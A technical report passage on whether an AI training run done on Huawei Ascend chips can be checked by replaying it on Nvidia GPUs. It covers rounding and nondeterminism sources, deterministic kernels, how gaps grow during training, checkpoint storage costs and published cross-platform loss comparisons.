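Exponentials, reciprocals and square roots are another source of differences. For its fast versions of these functions, Nvidia usually publishes only a maximum error. Xie and Su (2026), in *SFU-Sim*, point out that two implementations can both stay within such a limit and still return different bits. They worked out how Nvidia's special function unit computes these functions. For 2ˣ, it splits x into a whole part and a fraction, uses the first six bits of the fraction to pick one of 64 quadratic formulas, and evaluates that formula.

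The special function unit appears to have changed less between generations than the Tensor Core. Xie and Su used one set of formulas to reproduce its results for all 2³² possible FP32 inputs on an A100, an RTX 4060 and a Blackwell workstation card. The instructions that run before and after the unit's calculation can still change the final result. For x below −126, the standard version of the exponential halves x before the calculation and squares the result afterward, which preserves very small values. A faster version skips these steps and returns zero. Ascend chips compute exponentials on a separate vector unit, and no comparable formulas for it seem to be public.

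Attention involves all of these choices. It turns a token's scores s₁, s₂, … into weights with the softmax formula:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ − m) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ − m)

Here m is the largest score. Subtracting it prevents overflow without changing the exact answer. FlashAttention kernels work through the keys in blocks, keeping running totals and the largest score so far. When a new block contains a higher score, the kernel multiplies the earlier totals by exp(m_old − m_new), which rounds them again. The block size therefore affects the result. On Ascend, Chen and colleagues replaced FlashAttention with Huawei's own fused attention kernel, which may use different block sizes.

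### Identical GPUs with different software

Cankaya measured how much such choices matter for inference on Nvidia GPUs. The experiments ran unmodified versions of two common inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, on rented machines, generally with prompts of about 10,000 tokens. Reruns on the same setup matched bit for bit as long as the batch size (the number of requests processed together) was also unchanged. They matched even between two cloud providers that used different versions of the A100.

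Changing the batch size generally changed the results for a given request, because it altered the matrix shapes and so the choice of kernel. The text of the other requests in the batch never made a difference. Batch size also had no effect when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Running the layers on one, two or four A100s gave the same results, since splitting them up only moves numbers from one chip to the next. Updating CUDA from 12.8 to 12.9 didn't change the results either.

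Moving from CUDA 11.8 to 12.1 on A100s changed the hidden states of the model Qwen 2.5 7B (the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer) by 1–5%, measured as the size of the difference relative to the size of the whole list. Cankaya attributes this to changes in cuBLAS that led it to select different kernels, with the differences building up through the layers. By comparison, a single rounding to BF16 changes a number by at most about 0.4%.

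Cankaya also gives a rough ranking of the causes, from largest to smallest:

1. the number format
2. the attention implementation
3. the GPU model
4. the remaining factors, such as batch size, the division of matrices across chips, and whether the model is reading a prompt or generating text

On this ranking, changing the attention kernel on one GPU typically changes the numbers more than moving the same kernel to another Nvidia GPU. The ranking is informal and covers only Nvidia chips, but it shows that a verifier has to match the software as well as the chips.

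Nvidia guarantees that cuBLAS results repeat exactly on GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of cores, but only within one version of the toolkit, according to documentation quoted in a thread on its developer forum, *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*. For another set of matrix routines, Nvidia warns that even the memory layout or the number of threads can change the exact bits of the result.

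A verifier might need to use software with a known bug. Nvidia's *cuBLAS Patches* lists a split-K error introduced in version 12.6.3 that could produce incorrect output for certain matrix sizes on Hopper and some newer GPUs. If the bug affected an honest run, a replay on the corrected version would not match that run.

Software can also differ in what it computes, not just in how it rounds. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on 64 Ascend 910C chips, in which one program generated text and another trained the model on it. The two programs didn't apply the same limit to certain activation values, and they loaded one of the model's correction terms in different precisions. Training collapsed around step 130. After the developers fixed both mismatches, training remained stable for all 150 steps of the test. A verifier who ports an Ascend run to Nvidia would have to rule out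 errors like these before attributing differences to rounding.

### Atomic additions in the backward pass

Different cuBLAS versions or attention kernels round differently, but each setup gives the same answer every time. Atomic additions can make the answer vary from run to run on a single setup, because the order in which the threads add depends on details such as memory delays and clock speed. Cankaya found such variation only in some models with weights compressed to integers. For Qwen3-8B, switching to a kernel without atomic additions eliminated it.

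Atomic additions are more common in training, especially in the backward pass. *DASH* (2026) explains how they arise in attention. A typical kernel gives each core a block of keys and values, and the core can sum the gradients for that block itself. But the gradient for a query needs contributions from every block, so many cores have to add to it. With atomic additions, each core adds its contribution as soon as it is ready.

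This affects most attention computations. *FoldAttention* (2026) tested kernels without a deterministic mode switched on and found that they reproduced their results bit for bit on at most 8% of the input shapes. Cankaya notes that some normalization kernels also use atomic additions for weight gradients.

### Adding gradients across chips

Large training runs divide each batch among many chips. Every chip computes gradients for its share, and a communication library adds them together, an operation known as all-reduce. The library can pass partial sums around a ring of chips or combine them in pairs, like a tree. Suppose four chips hold the values 256, 1, 1 and 1 for the same gradient, and the library adds in BF16:

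| Route | Order of addition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ring starting at the first chip | ((256 + 1) + 1) + 1 | 256 |
| Ring starting at the second chip | ((1 + 1) + 1) + 256 | 260 |
| Tree | (256 + 1) + (1 + 1) | 258 |

The exact total is 259, which BF16 can't represent. A ring normally starts at different chips for different parts of the gradient, so both ring results could occur within one all-reduce. Adding in FP32 makes the differences much smaller.

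NCCL chooses among several such routes based on the amount of data and the network, and HCCL has its own algorithms. The grouping of gradients also depends on the number of chips, so a verifier who replays part of an 8,192-chip run on 64 chips will group them differently, even with the same vendor's library.

HCCL's sums can also vary from run to run. Huawei's *HCCL_DETERMINISTIC* documents a setting with three values:

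- "false", the default, leaves deterministic computation off.
- "true" makes repeated operations give the same output on the same hardware with the same input. On the newer Atlas A3 machines, some configurations are already deterministic without it.
- "strict" also imposes a uniform order of addition. It requires the same number of chips in every server, does not work in saturation mode, and slows communication further. Huawei recommends it for inference rather than training.

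Huawei presents deterministic computation mainly as a debugging aid and warns that it reduces performance.

*DeepSeek-V4* avoids rings and trees when summing the gradients of its mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few of many specialized blocks. The chips first exchange their separate gradients, and each chip then adds its share locally in FP32. A verifier could copy this scheme on other hardware more easily than the internal workings of NCCL. But the chips also round the gradients to BF16 before sending them, which halves the amount of data. This rounding is stochastic, with a higher chance of rounding to the nearer value, so a replay would need the same random numbers.

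### Random numbers

The two runs also need matching random numbers for dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training so that the model doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Different software can use different random number generators, or assign the same numbers to threads in a different order, so the same seed may zero different values on Nvidia and Ascend chips.

If the two runs use different random number generators for dropout, they drop different values, and the resulting error is far larger than a rounding error. When each run independently drops 10% of the values, a value is dropped in one run but not the other in 18% of positions (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). No sensible tolerance could cover this. The prover and verifier would have to use the same generator in software, or the prover would have to save a record of which values were dropped. Many large language models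 now train without dropout, which avoids the problem.

*Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), about another model in China Telecom's TeleChat family, lists four usual causes of trouble when training moves to Ascend-type accelerators: the handling of randomness, and differences in what an operation computes, in the precision of sums, and in the optimizer. Before a training run on thousands of devices, the developers found that the loss, the measure of the model's error, diverged substantially between two hardware platforms.

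### The cost of deterministic kernels

Fixing the order of every sum takes extra time because some cores have to wait for others. According to *FoldAttention*, the deterministic backward pass takes 24% longer than the ordinary one in FlashAttention-3 and 19% longer in FlashAttention-4.

Better kernels can avoid most of this slowdown. *FoldAttention* proposes a way to sum the query gradients that gives the same bits whatever order they are added in. With this method, the time for a full training step of a 1-billion-parameter model was within 0.5% of the time with nondeterministic kernels. Three separate 2,000-step training runs ended with bit-identical weights.

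*DeepSeek-V4* describes deterministic kernels for a much larger model. In the attention backward pass, each core writes to its own buffer, and a later step adds the buffers in a fixed order. In the mixture-of-experts layers, DeepSeek computes the order of the tokens beforehand and keeps the data from different chips separate, whereas the chips' write positions in a shared buffer would normally be set at run time. Where a small matrix multiplication still needs split-K, one kernel saves the partial sums and a second adds them in a fixed order.

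DeepSeek also made its kernels batch-invariant, so that the result for a token doesn't depend on its position in the batch. It replaced cuBLAS with its own library, DeepGEMM, and stopped using split-K in most cases. For attention during text generation, it wrote one kernel that processes a sequence on a single core and another that splits the sequence across several cores. Both kernels add in the same order.

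DeepSeek calls the overall overhead "minimal" and the overhead of batch-invariant text generation "negligible", but gives no percentages. Cankaya puts the throughput loss from Thinking Machines Lab's earlier batch-invariant kernels at about 20%. DeepSeek's result suggests that a developer with enough engineers can get the loss well below that.

Some kernels also produce the same result regardless of the number of chips. *Detent* (2026), a paper on batch-invariant inference, describes a set of kernels called TBIK that add numbers in the same order however many chips share a matrix multiplication. This would help a verifier whose cluster is smaller than the prover's.

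None of these kernels makes different vendors' chips produce identical results. TileLang, which DeepSeek uses to write many of its kernels, lets a programmer fix the order of addition to match a reference CUDA kernel. A programmer could write an Ascend kernel that follows the same order, but the chip's Cube unit would still round differently. Nvidia's CUB library can produce bit-identical sums on different Nvidia GPUs by grouping numbers by exponent before adding them. This guarantee covers only plain sums on Nvidia chips, and extending it to whole training runs across vendors would require all the vendors to adopt the same arithmetic standard.

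### Running PyTorch code on Ascend

PyTorch code runs on Ascend through the torch_npu add-on, which maps each PyTorch operation to a CANN kernel. On Nvidia GPUs, PyTorch can also use a compiler, TorchInductor, to generate fused kernels for a particular model. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Zheng Yu's field study of inference on 16 Ascend 910 chips, reports that TorchInductor was not available on them. The kernels came from Huawei's library or were compiled in advance, and operations that neither covered ran one at a time. A replay can therefore round intermediate results that the original run kept in FP32, or the reverse.

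CANN's Graph Engine, which compiles whole networks, can also merge operations before the chip runs them. To reproduce the resulting rounding, a verifier would need the compiler's optimized program as well as the prover's original code.

Huawei's kernel library requires larger changes because, Chen and colleagues write, it lacks many of the less common operations. They found convolutions slow in CANN 8.0, so they replaced them with equivalent matrix multiplications. After aligning how two Ascend training frameworks loaded data, they still saw a small difference in loss between them, which they attribute to fused kernels and to randomness in computation and communication.

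Yu needed twelve patches to get two models running correctly. One fault appeared only when the model's layers were split across several groups of chips. The software merged separate streams of values at the boundary between groups, which corrupted the output without an error message. Yu recommends comparing intermediate results with a trusted implementation layer by layer, because many of the hardest bugs produced no error. A verifier would need to do the same for a port in either direction.

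Developers who move training code to Ascend generally aim for less than an exact match. *TrainBridge* (2026) ported five training workloads from GPUs to Ascend 910C chips. For one language model, the port had to bring the loss on held-out text below 3.28 at the same training step as the original. Passing this test shows that the port trains about as well as the original, but many different sets of weights could pass it.

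Huawei supports deterministic training through torch_npu. Its list of supported operations, *确定性计算API支持清单*, includes matrix multiplication, layer normalization and sums. Like PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms*, Huawei's deterministic mode covers only reruns on the same hardware and software. Huawei warns that the mode may slow training and that only the first effective setting in a thread counts, so a later command to turn it on may have no effect. The mode must also be set in the same process as the network. A verifier should therefore ask for evidence that the original run was repeatable, such as two matching runs of the same segment on the prover's chips, instead of relying on the line of code that turns the mode on.

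If both the Ascend run and the Nvidia replay are deterministic, their results will still differ, but by the same amount each time. A verifier with access to both kinds of chip could then rerun a segment, stop after any operation, and find where the results first differ.

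## How rounding differences grow during training

Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so once two chips compute slightly different updates, they start the next step from different weights. The old difference remains, and the new step adds another. After a few hundred steps, the total difference between the two sets of weights depends far more on the training process than on the size of the original rounding errors.

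### A formula for the gap

Let e(t) be the gap between the replayed and declared weights at step t. As long as the gap is small,

e(t+1) ≈ J(t) e(t) + d(t)

Here d(t) is the fresh rounding difference, how far apart the two chips' updates would be if both started from the same weights. J(t) is the step's sensitivity, how strongly a small change in the starting weights affects the resulting weights.

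In plain gradient descent, each step subtracts the gradient times the learning rate η from the weights. If the replay's weights are off by e, its gradient is off by about He, where the matrix H describes the curvature of the loss (how fast the gradient changes as the weights change). The step therefore turns the gap e into about e − ηHe, so J = I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix. With an optimizer such as Adam, e also has to include the gap in the running averages.

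Along a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies the gap by 1 − ηh. The table shows the result of 1,000 steps with η = 0.1, if every step adds the same small difference d:

| Curvature h | Factor per step | Gap after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (valley) | 0.5 | 2d |
| 0 (flat) | 1 | 1,000d |
| −0.1 (ridge) | 1.01 | about 2,100,000d |
| 21 (very steep valley) | −1.1 | grows until the formula no longer applies |

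In an ordinary valley, both runs move toward the same lowest point, so the gap between them stays small. On flat ground, nothing shrinks the old differences, so they add up. If their signs were random, they would partly cancel, and the total would be nearer 32d. On a ridge, the gap grows because the two runs roll down opposite sides. It also grows in a very steep valley, where each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last.

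A real network has all of these directions at once. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, measured them for a small image classifier with 4,810 weights. They computed how the final weights responded to small changes in the initial ones, which in effect multiplies together the J of every step. Training left changes along about 3,000 directions almost unchanged, magnified those along about 500, some by orders of magnitude, and shrank those along about 750. Changes along the neutral directions had almost no effect on the classifier's predictions for normal test images, so the distance between two sets of weights can include differences that hardly affect what the model does.

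### Routing, overflow and Adam's first update

The formula assumes that a small change in the weights produces a small change in the next update, but in some parts of language-model training it can produce a large one.

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a paper on a reinforcement learning system, gives the example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 in one program but to experts 2 and 8 in another, although both programs use the same weights. If experts 7 and 8 have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks. Expert 8 is then trained on a token that should have gone to expert 7.

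Such flips are common. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the experts selected by two programs running the same model, which had 24 layers and used four experts per token. On average, the selections differed in 3.69 layers per token, and they matched in all 24 layers for only 8.0% of tokens. The differences in the model's output scores were almost twice as large for tokens with mismatches in seven or more layers as for tokens with none. The paper compared two programs rather than two vendors' chips, but repeating a run on another vendor's chips also changes the program.

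*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes a remedy from reinforcement learning, which is to record which experts the text-generating program chose and make the training program use the same ones. The training program still computes each chosen expert's weight itself, so the router can keep learning. A prover could record its choices for a verifier in the same way. With four experts in each of 24 layers and one byte per choice, this would take 96 bytes per token. The verifier should follow a recorded choice only where its own scores were nearly tied, because otherwise the prover could use the record to steer the training.

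Overflow can turn a tiny rounding difference into a skipped update. Training in FP16 usually multiplies the loss by a large factor so that small gradients don't round to zero, and skips the step if any gradient becomes infinite. A total of 65,519 rounds to 65,504, the largest finite FP16 number, but 65,520 rounds to infinity. If two chips computed totals on either side of that boundary, one would update every weight and the other would skip the update. An Ascend chip in saturation mode would return 65,504 in both cases, so the software might not skip the step.

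*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports a related problem in gradient clipping, which scales down gradients whose overall size exceeds a limit. If that size is infinite, the scaling factor becomes zero. The batch then has no effect, and the optimizer updates the weights using only its average of earlier gradients. Neither problem should be common in BF16 runs, because the format has a wider range.

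Adam magnifies small differences most on its very first update. It divides a running average of the gradient, m, by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, v:

change in weight = −η · m / (√v + ε)

On the first step, after Adam's standard correction for starting its averages at zero, m equals the gradient g and √v equals |g|. The weight therefore changes by −η · g / (|g| + ε), which is close to η in size even for a small gradient, as long as |g| is well above ε. Suppose large positive and negative contributions to a gradient nearly cancel, so that one chip gets +10⁻⁶ and the other −10⁻⁶. With ε = 10⁻⁸, as in *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the first chip lowers the weight by 0.99η and the second raises it by the same amount.

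Later in training, the same difference matters much less. If a weight's gradients have typically been around 10⁻³, and each new gradient makes up a tenth of the average m, the same change of sign alters the update by only about 0.0002η. Developers also normally start with a low learning rate and raise it gradually, which limits the damage from the first step. In Altenbernd and colleagues' runs, this warm-up lasted 1,000 steps.

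### The effect of changing one weight

In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues tested how sensitive training is to a single small disturbance. They trained a network to a chosen step, copied it and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies to the end with deterministic computation and the same data in the same order. Without the disturbance, the copies stayed identical.

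Most of the experiments used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on an Nvidia GPU. To see whether two trained networks had found the same solution, the experimenters moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measured how much the loss rose along the way. A large rise, called a barrier, means the networks had settled in different low-loss regions.

Changing one weight by about 0.01% of its typical size at the start of training was enough to create a barrier. Kwok and colleagues note that this is well below the noise that hardware normally causes. The same disturbances had much less effect only 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only disturbances of about 10% of the scale of the initial weights produced a barrier. A longer warm-up or a wider, shallower network made training more stable, while Adam made it less stable.

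They also fine-tuned larger pre-trained models, including the language models BERT and OLMo-1B. These generally tolerated larger disturbances than untrained networks did, but more pre-training didn't always help. On two of the BERT tasks, the model with the most pre-training had the largest barriers.

Two copies' weights can end up far apart even when the barrier between them is low. In one fine-tuning experiment with a larger image classifier, the barrier was zero, yet the copies ended 39.4 units apart after a disturbance of size 0.00001 and 40.4 units apart after one of size 0.01. Making the disturbance 1,000 times larger increased the final distance by less than 3%. This is a serious problem for a verifier who compares weights, because after enough steps the verifier can infer almost nothing from the distance about the size of the original disturbance.

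The formula above allows exponential growth, but Kwok and colleagues did not find it in the weight distances for ResNet-20. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) found a clear exponential phase in small fully connected networks, lasting up to about 30 passes through the data. The two results may be compatible, since fast early growth can level off once the copies are far apart. Either way, a verifier cannot extrapolate from the gap over ten steps to the gap over a thousand.

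### Identical training runs of a language model

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports measurements at a larger scale. The experimenters trained a model with 1 billion parameters three times on Nvidia H200 GPUs, with the same starting weights, data, code and settings. They left deterministic mode off. Two runs used one machine and the third used another.

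After the first step, the weights differed by 0.00025% of their overall size. After 100 steps, they differed by 1.9% between runs on the same machine and 2.0% across machines, roughly 8,000 times the gap after the first step. Changing machines therefore had almost no effect on the size of the gap. The loss, logged to four digits, first differed somewhere between steps 7 and 26, so a verifier who watched only the loss would have noticed the gap later than one who checked the weights.

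In a full run of 69,369 steps, the gap kept growing until the two models' weights were nearly unrelated. Two unrelated sets of weights of equal size are about 141% of that size apart. Two runs from the same seed ended 134% apart, compared with 142% for runs from different seeds. By step 2,500, the same-seed runs were already 86% as far apart as runs from different seeds. After step 10,000, however, their loss on held-out text stayed within about 0.01 of the average for the different-seed runs.

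The experimenters also compared a 150-million-parameter model with an earlier run by the research institute Ai2, which had used different library versions and probably another type of GPU. After 1,250 steps, the two runs were 115% apart, compared with 112% for two of the experimenters' own runs on H200s. By that stage, the change of setup added very little to the gap that nondeterminism alone had produced.

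### Training on faulty chips

Research on silent data corruption also compares a correct run with one in which the hardware sometimes returns wrong numbers. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) took 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired them with healthy ones. They don't name the chips. With a deterministic compiler, all the healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the faults.

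In one experiment, Ma and colleagues copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one after every step. The gradients never differed by more than 5.1%, even on the worst machine. In another, they let both machines train without copying the weights, which drifted steadily apart, although the training loss looked the same on every machine. The drift was about equally fast on most of the faulty machines, even though some made errors millions of times more often than others. One faulty machine matched its healthy partner exactly until step 450 and then diverged quickly. Ma and colleagues conclude that the speed of the drift probably depends on the shape of the loss surface rather than on the faults themselves.

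Copying the weights after every step resets the gap to zero, just as a verifier does by starting each segment from the prover's checkpoint.

Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the matrix multiplications of small language models on an Nvidia L40S. The faults changed the final weights in every run but often had no visible effect on the loss. Flipping bits of the significand, where rounding differences also occur, made no noticeable difference to the loss after 1,000 steps.

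Xia and colleagues' experiments more closely resemble replaying a segment from the middle of a run. They resumed training two language models, with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, from a checkpoint at step 1,221 and continued for 814 steps on Nvidia A100s. Regularly injecting a few errors moved the weights by 0.69%. With a protection system that caught or weakened most of the errors, the drift was below 0.03%, and part of that was probably ordinary run-to-run variation. The H200 runs, without deliberate faults, had drifted about 70 times as far in their first 100 steps. The models and learning rates differed, so the comparison is loose, but it fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that training becomes more stable after the start.

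The effect of an error depends on where it occurs as well as on its size. Xia and colleagues found that errors in attention's queries and keys had only a small immediate effect on the loss but left the largest differences at the end of training. Errors in the values and in the feed-forward layers caused larger jumps in the loss, which mostly faded. A port that computes queries or keys slightly differently could therefore look harmless at first.

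### Choosing the length of a segment

All these experiments support using short segments. Over a single step, an honest replay differs from the declared weights only by the rounding differences from that step, so a false declaration is easier to detect. Over a long segment, these differences grow, and the tolerance has to grow with them. In the 1-billion-parameter runs, a first segment of 2,500 steps would have been far too long, because an honest replay would have ended almost as far from the declared weights as a run with a different seed.

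The main cost of short segments is storage. A checkpoint that holds the weights and Adam's two running averages in FP32 takes 12 bytes per parameter, or about 3.4 terabytes for a model the size of China Telecom's. For a run of 100,000 steps, the prover would have to store:

| Steps per segment | Checkpoints | Total storage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 342,000 terabytes |
| 100 | 1,000 | 3,420 terabytes |
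| 1,000 | 100 | 342 terabytes |

Saving the checkpoints in BF16 would take less space but defeat the purpose, because the rounding alone would create a far larger difference than the chips produce in one training step.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same seed, software version and deterministic settings, and still got different weights. They estimated that comparing weights at every step would take more than 140 times the storage of their method, which records how the original run rounded certain numbers.

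A prover whose training is deterministic may avoid most of the storage. It could commit to a hash of the checkpoint at every step but keep only every thousandth checkpoint. If the verifier picked a step in between, the prover would rerun the training on its own chips from the last checkpoint saved before that step and hand over a checkpoint that matched the hash. The verifier could then replay very short segments. Hashing terabytes at every step would take time, and the prover's chips would have to reproduce the original run exactly.

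Starting each segment from the prover's checkpoint removes differences caused by cheating as well as those caused by rounding. A prover who altered each segment by slightly less than the tolerance could move the weights a long way over the whole run and still pass every check.

The first few hundred steps need separate treatment. Kwok and colleagues' figure of 0.5% would be 500 steps in a run of 100,000, although they measured it on a small image classifier and nobody knows whether it applies to a large language model. The prover could save checkpoints much more often during this period. Saving one at each of the first 100 steps would take 342 terabytes, the same as saving one every 1,000 steps throughout the run. The verifier could also emulate the prover's chip for a few of these early steps, which would be too slow for the rest of the training.

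The verifier can often check the starting weights exactly, since they come from a random number generator and no training has happened yet. In the H200 experiment, one seed reproduced the published starting weights exactly for each Ai2 run checked, despite the different software. The same check would work on another vendor's chips as long as both parties used the same generator.

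## Measured gaps between runs on Nvidia and other chips

A team that moves training from Nvidia GPUs to other chips normally checks that the new setup trains as well as the old one. A few teams have published such checks, which are the closest thing to a measurement of how much an honest replay on another vendor's chips would differ from the original run. The Ling Team at the Chinese company Ant Group published two, in *Every FLOP Counts* (March 2025) and *Every Activation Boosted* (October 2025). The others are in *TrainBridge* and the MindVL report by Chen and colleagues.

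| Source | Model | Chips | Length | Quantity compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Every FLOP Counts* | Ling-Plus, 290 billion parameters | two unnamed accelerators, "A" and "D" | 9 trillion tokens in all, share per chip unclear | 22 benchmark scores | median 0.3 points, largest 6.7 |
| *Every Activation Boosted* | Ling-flash-2.0, 103 billion parameters | Nvidia Hopper and unnamed "non-Hopper" GPUs | more than 1,000 steps | loss | mean within one-thousandth |
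| Chen and colleagues | image and language model | Ascend, and Nvidia-style software on unspecified chips | one shared training set | benchmark scores | within 1.5 points |
| *TrainBridge* | language model the size of GPT-2 small | 8 Nvidia H100s and 8 Ascend 910Cs | same number of steps | loss on held-out text | both below 3.28, gap not reported |

### Ling-Plus on five kinds of accelerator

The Ling Team pre-trained Ling-Plus on five kinds of accelerator, mainly because the fastest chips were scarce and expensive. The team estimated that training on a trillion tokens cost about 6.35 million yuan on its fastest chips and 5.08 million on a lower-specification system.

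*Every FLOP Counts* lists the chips' specifications but not their names. Device D performs 989 trillion operations per second and has 80 GB of memory, which matches the figures Chen and colleagues give for Nvidia's H800. Device A, with 370 trillion operations per second and 64 GB, is close to Huawei's Ascend 910B2, with 376 trillion and 64 GB. The comparison between A and D is therefore probably between Ascend and Nvidia chips, but this is a guess based on their specifications.

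Before the large-scale training, the team checked that basic operations and communication algorithms gave consistent results on the different platforms, allowing for small rounding errors. Even so, the loss converged differently after training moved between platforms. The team then compared the training frameworks module by module, starting with the forward pass, which runs data through the model. It found differences in how the platforms split matrices across chips and computed the auxiliary loss, an extra term in mixture-of-experts training that spreads the work evenly among the experts. It also found errors in some communication operations. After aligning the forward pass, the team checked the backward pass and found mistakes in the gradients, particularly in the router.

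A verifier who ports a prover's code could easily introduce similar faults, and an honest prover would then fail the check. Testing operations one at a time would not be enough to catch these faults, since the Ling Team's operations had already passed such tests. The layer-by-layer comparison that Yu recommends would also have to cover gradients and communication steps.

The team reports "complete alignment" of the forward pass but gives no numerical threshold. The phrase probably doesn't mean bit-exact agreement, because different vendors' matrix units round so differently.

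The benchmark scores of the two versions of Ling-Plus are very close. The largest gap, 6.7 points, is on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, so it amounts to two problems. Device A's version scored higher on 12 of the 22 tests and Device D's on 9, with one tie. The two versions are labeled only by accelerator, and the results don't show how much of their training they shared, so it would be unsafe to treat them as two complete runs from the same starting weights.

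Some of the team's methods would make a replay harder on any chip. One of them, EDiT, lets groups of chips train separately for a while before combining their weights. The groups can combine weights after a set time instead of a set number of steps, so faster chips make more updates. A replay on chips of a different speed would then make a different number of updates, unless the prover had recorded how many each group made.

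The team's software also responded automatically to sudden jumps in the loss. It skipped the affected update and retried the step later, and if the jump recurred, it lowered the learning rate for that step. A small rounding difference could decide whether a loss counted as a jump, so two honest runs could take different actions. As with the router's choices, the prover should record these decisions, and the verifier should follow them only where the replayed loss was near the threshold for a jump.

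### Ling-flash-2.0 on Hopper and non-Hopper GPUs

By October 2025, the Ling Team had made agreement between platforms part of its development process, trying to keep algorithms and their results as close as possible across different kinds of chips. It also built tools to compare numerical results and used up to about 3% of its training resources to test changes to the framework.

The team plotted the difference in Ling-flash-2.0's loss between Hopper and non-Hopper GPUs. The difference moved above and below zero throughout the run, and its mean stayed within one-thousandth. The team concluded that such deviations were too small to affect how well the model trained.

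This is the most precise published figure of its kind, but it may not compare different vendors' chips. The "non-Hopper" GPUs could be an older Nvidia model, since one of the five accelerators in *Every FLOP Counts* has the same speed and memory as Nvidia's A100. The team trained the Ling 2.0 models in the FP8 number format, but three of those five earlier accelerators didn't support it, so one or both sides of the comparison may have used another format.

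The mean also doesn't show how large the individual differences are. If the loss is 0.02 higher on one chip at one step and 0.02 lower at the next, the mean difference over those two steps is zero. A mean close to zero is good evidence that neither chip trains consistently worse, which is what the Ling Team wanted to know. A verifier would need the typical size of the difference, ignoring its sign, and the largest difference in an honest run.

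In a footnote, the team explains that the loss rose during the first 1,000 steps because the training data had changed and the optimizer's state had not been loaded. The comparison therefore seems to have started from saved weights with the optimizer's running averages reset. If the optimizer was Adam, the reset made the first updates unusually sensitive to rounding, so it is somewhat reassuring that the losses stayed close. But the first 1,000 steps are not a good model of a replayed segment, because a proper replay would also load the running averages.

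*Every Activation Boosted* also reports that when the team trained its largest model, Ling-1T, in FP8, the loss stayed within 0.25% of a BF16 run over 900 billion tokens, with an average gap of about 0.1%. Changing the number format moved the loss by roughly as much as changing the chip did for Ling-flash-2.0. If a prover declared a BF16 run but used FP8, which is faster, a verifier who looked only at the loss could mistake the resulting gap for a hardware difference.

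Different learning rates and batch sizes can also produce nearly the same loss. When the Ling Team searched for good settings, it counted a combination as "near-optimal" if its loss was within 0.25% of the lowest for the same amount of computing. A close match in loss therefore doesn't show that the prover used the declared settings.

### Tests on Ascend chips

Chen and colleagues first tested the forward pass by feeding hundreds of identical inputs into their Ascend framework and into a standard implementation of the model. They found mean absolute and relative errors within 0.005, which is small for a whole model because it is little more than the effect of a single rounding to BF16. The test involved no training, so it doesn't show how the difference would grow.

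Chen and colleagues then trained on COCO, a public collection of captioned images, using the same training settings in their own framework and in others from the Nvidia ecosystem. The loss curves looked very similar, and the team considered the remaining differences acceptable because the programs loaded and processed the data in different ways. That is reasonable for developers who want to know whether their framework works, but the similarity should concern a verifier. The training data are one of the main things a replay is supposed to check, and the curves stayed close even though the programs handled the data differently.

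The final models, one trained with the Ascend framework and the other with Llama-Factory, scored within 1.5 points of each other on general benchmarks. Llama-Factory runs mainly on Nvidia GPUs but also supports Ascend, so both models may have been trained on the same vendor's chips.

*TrainBridge* reports porting 27 past entries in Modded-NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, from H100s to Ascend 910Cs. All 27 met the contest's loss limit of 3.28. But a GPU version that reached 3.27 and an Ascend version that reached 3.20 would both pass, even though the difference between them would be far larger than Ling's one-thousandth.

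*TrainBridge* also uses a limit of 0.01, but it applies to two Ascend programs and is not a measured gap between Nvidia and Ascend. After porting a model to Ascend, the experimenters rewrote the code to make it faster, and the faster program's final loss had to stay within 0.01 of the first port's. One such test trained a 600-million-parameter version of Qwen3 for 2,000 steps. The H100 run served only as a reference for speed.

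A limit of 0.01 is loose for verification, even between two programs on the same kind of chip. The late-stage losses of the same-seed and different-seed H200 runs differed by about that much, so a run with the wrong seed could plausibly pass.

On average, the first Ascend ports of the Modded-NanoGPT entries took 4.0 times as long as the H100 originals, and rewriting the ports reduced this to 2.0 times. The rewriting could include fused operators, which change where the chip rounds, so a verifier might have to accept a slower replay to keep the sequence of operations close to the prover's.

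### Huawei's criteria for moving from GPUs to Ascend

When developers move a model from GPUs to Huawei's chips, Huawei tells them to treat an average error of more than 1% in the loss as a mismatch. Huawei Ascend's *Accuracy Issue Overview and Scenarios* and MindStudio's *Foundation Model Training Accuracy Debugging Guide* both give this limit, which applies to the first few steps and to long runs. At a loss of 2, it allows an average difference of 0.02.

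Huawei also treats overflows and sudden jumps in the loss as a problem if they are more frequent than on the GPU. The same applies if the model performs worse on later tasks, even though its training loss matched.

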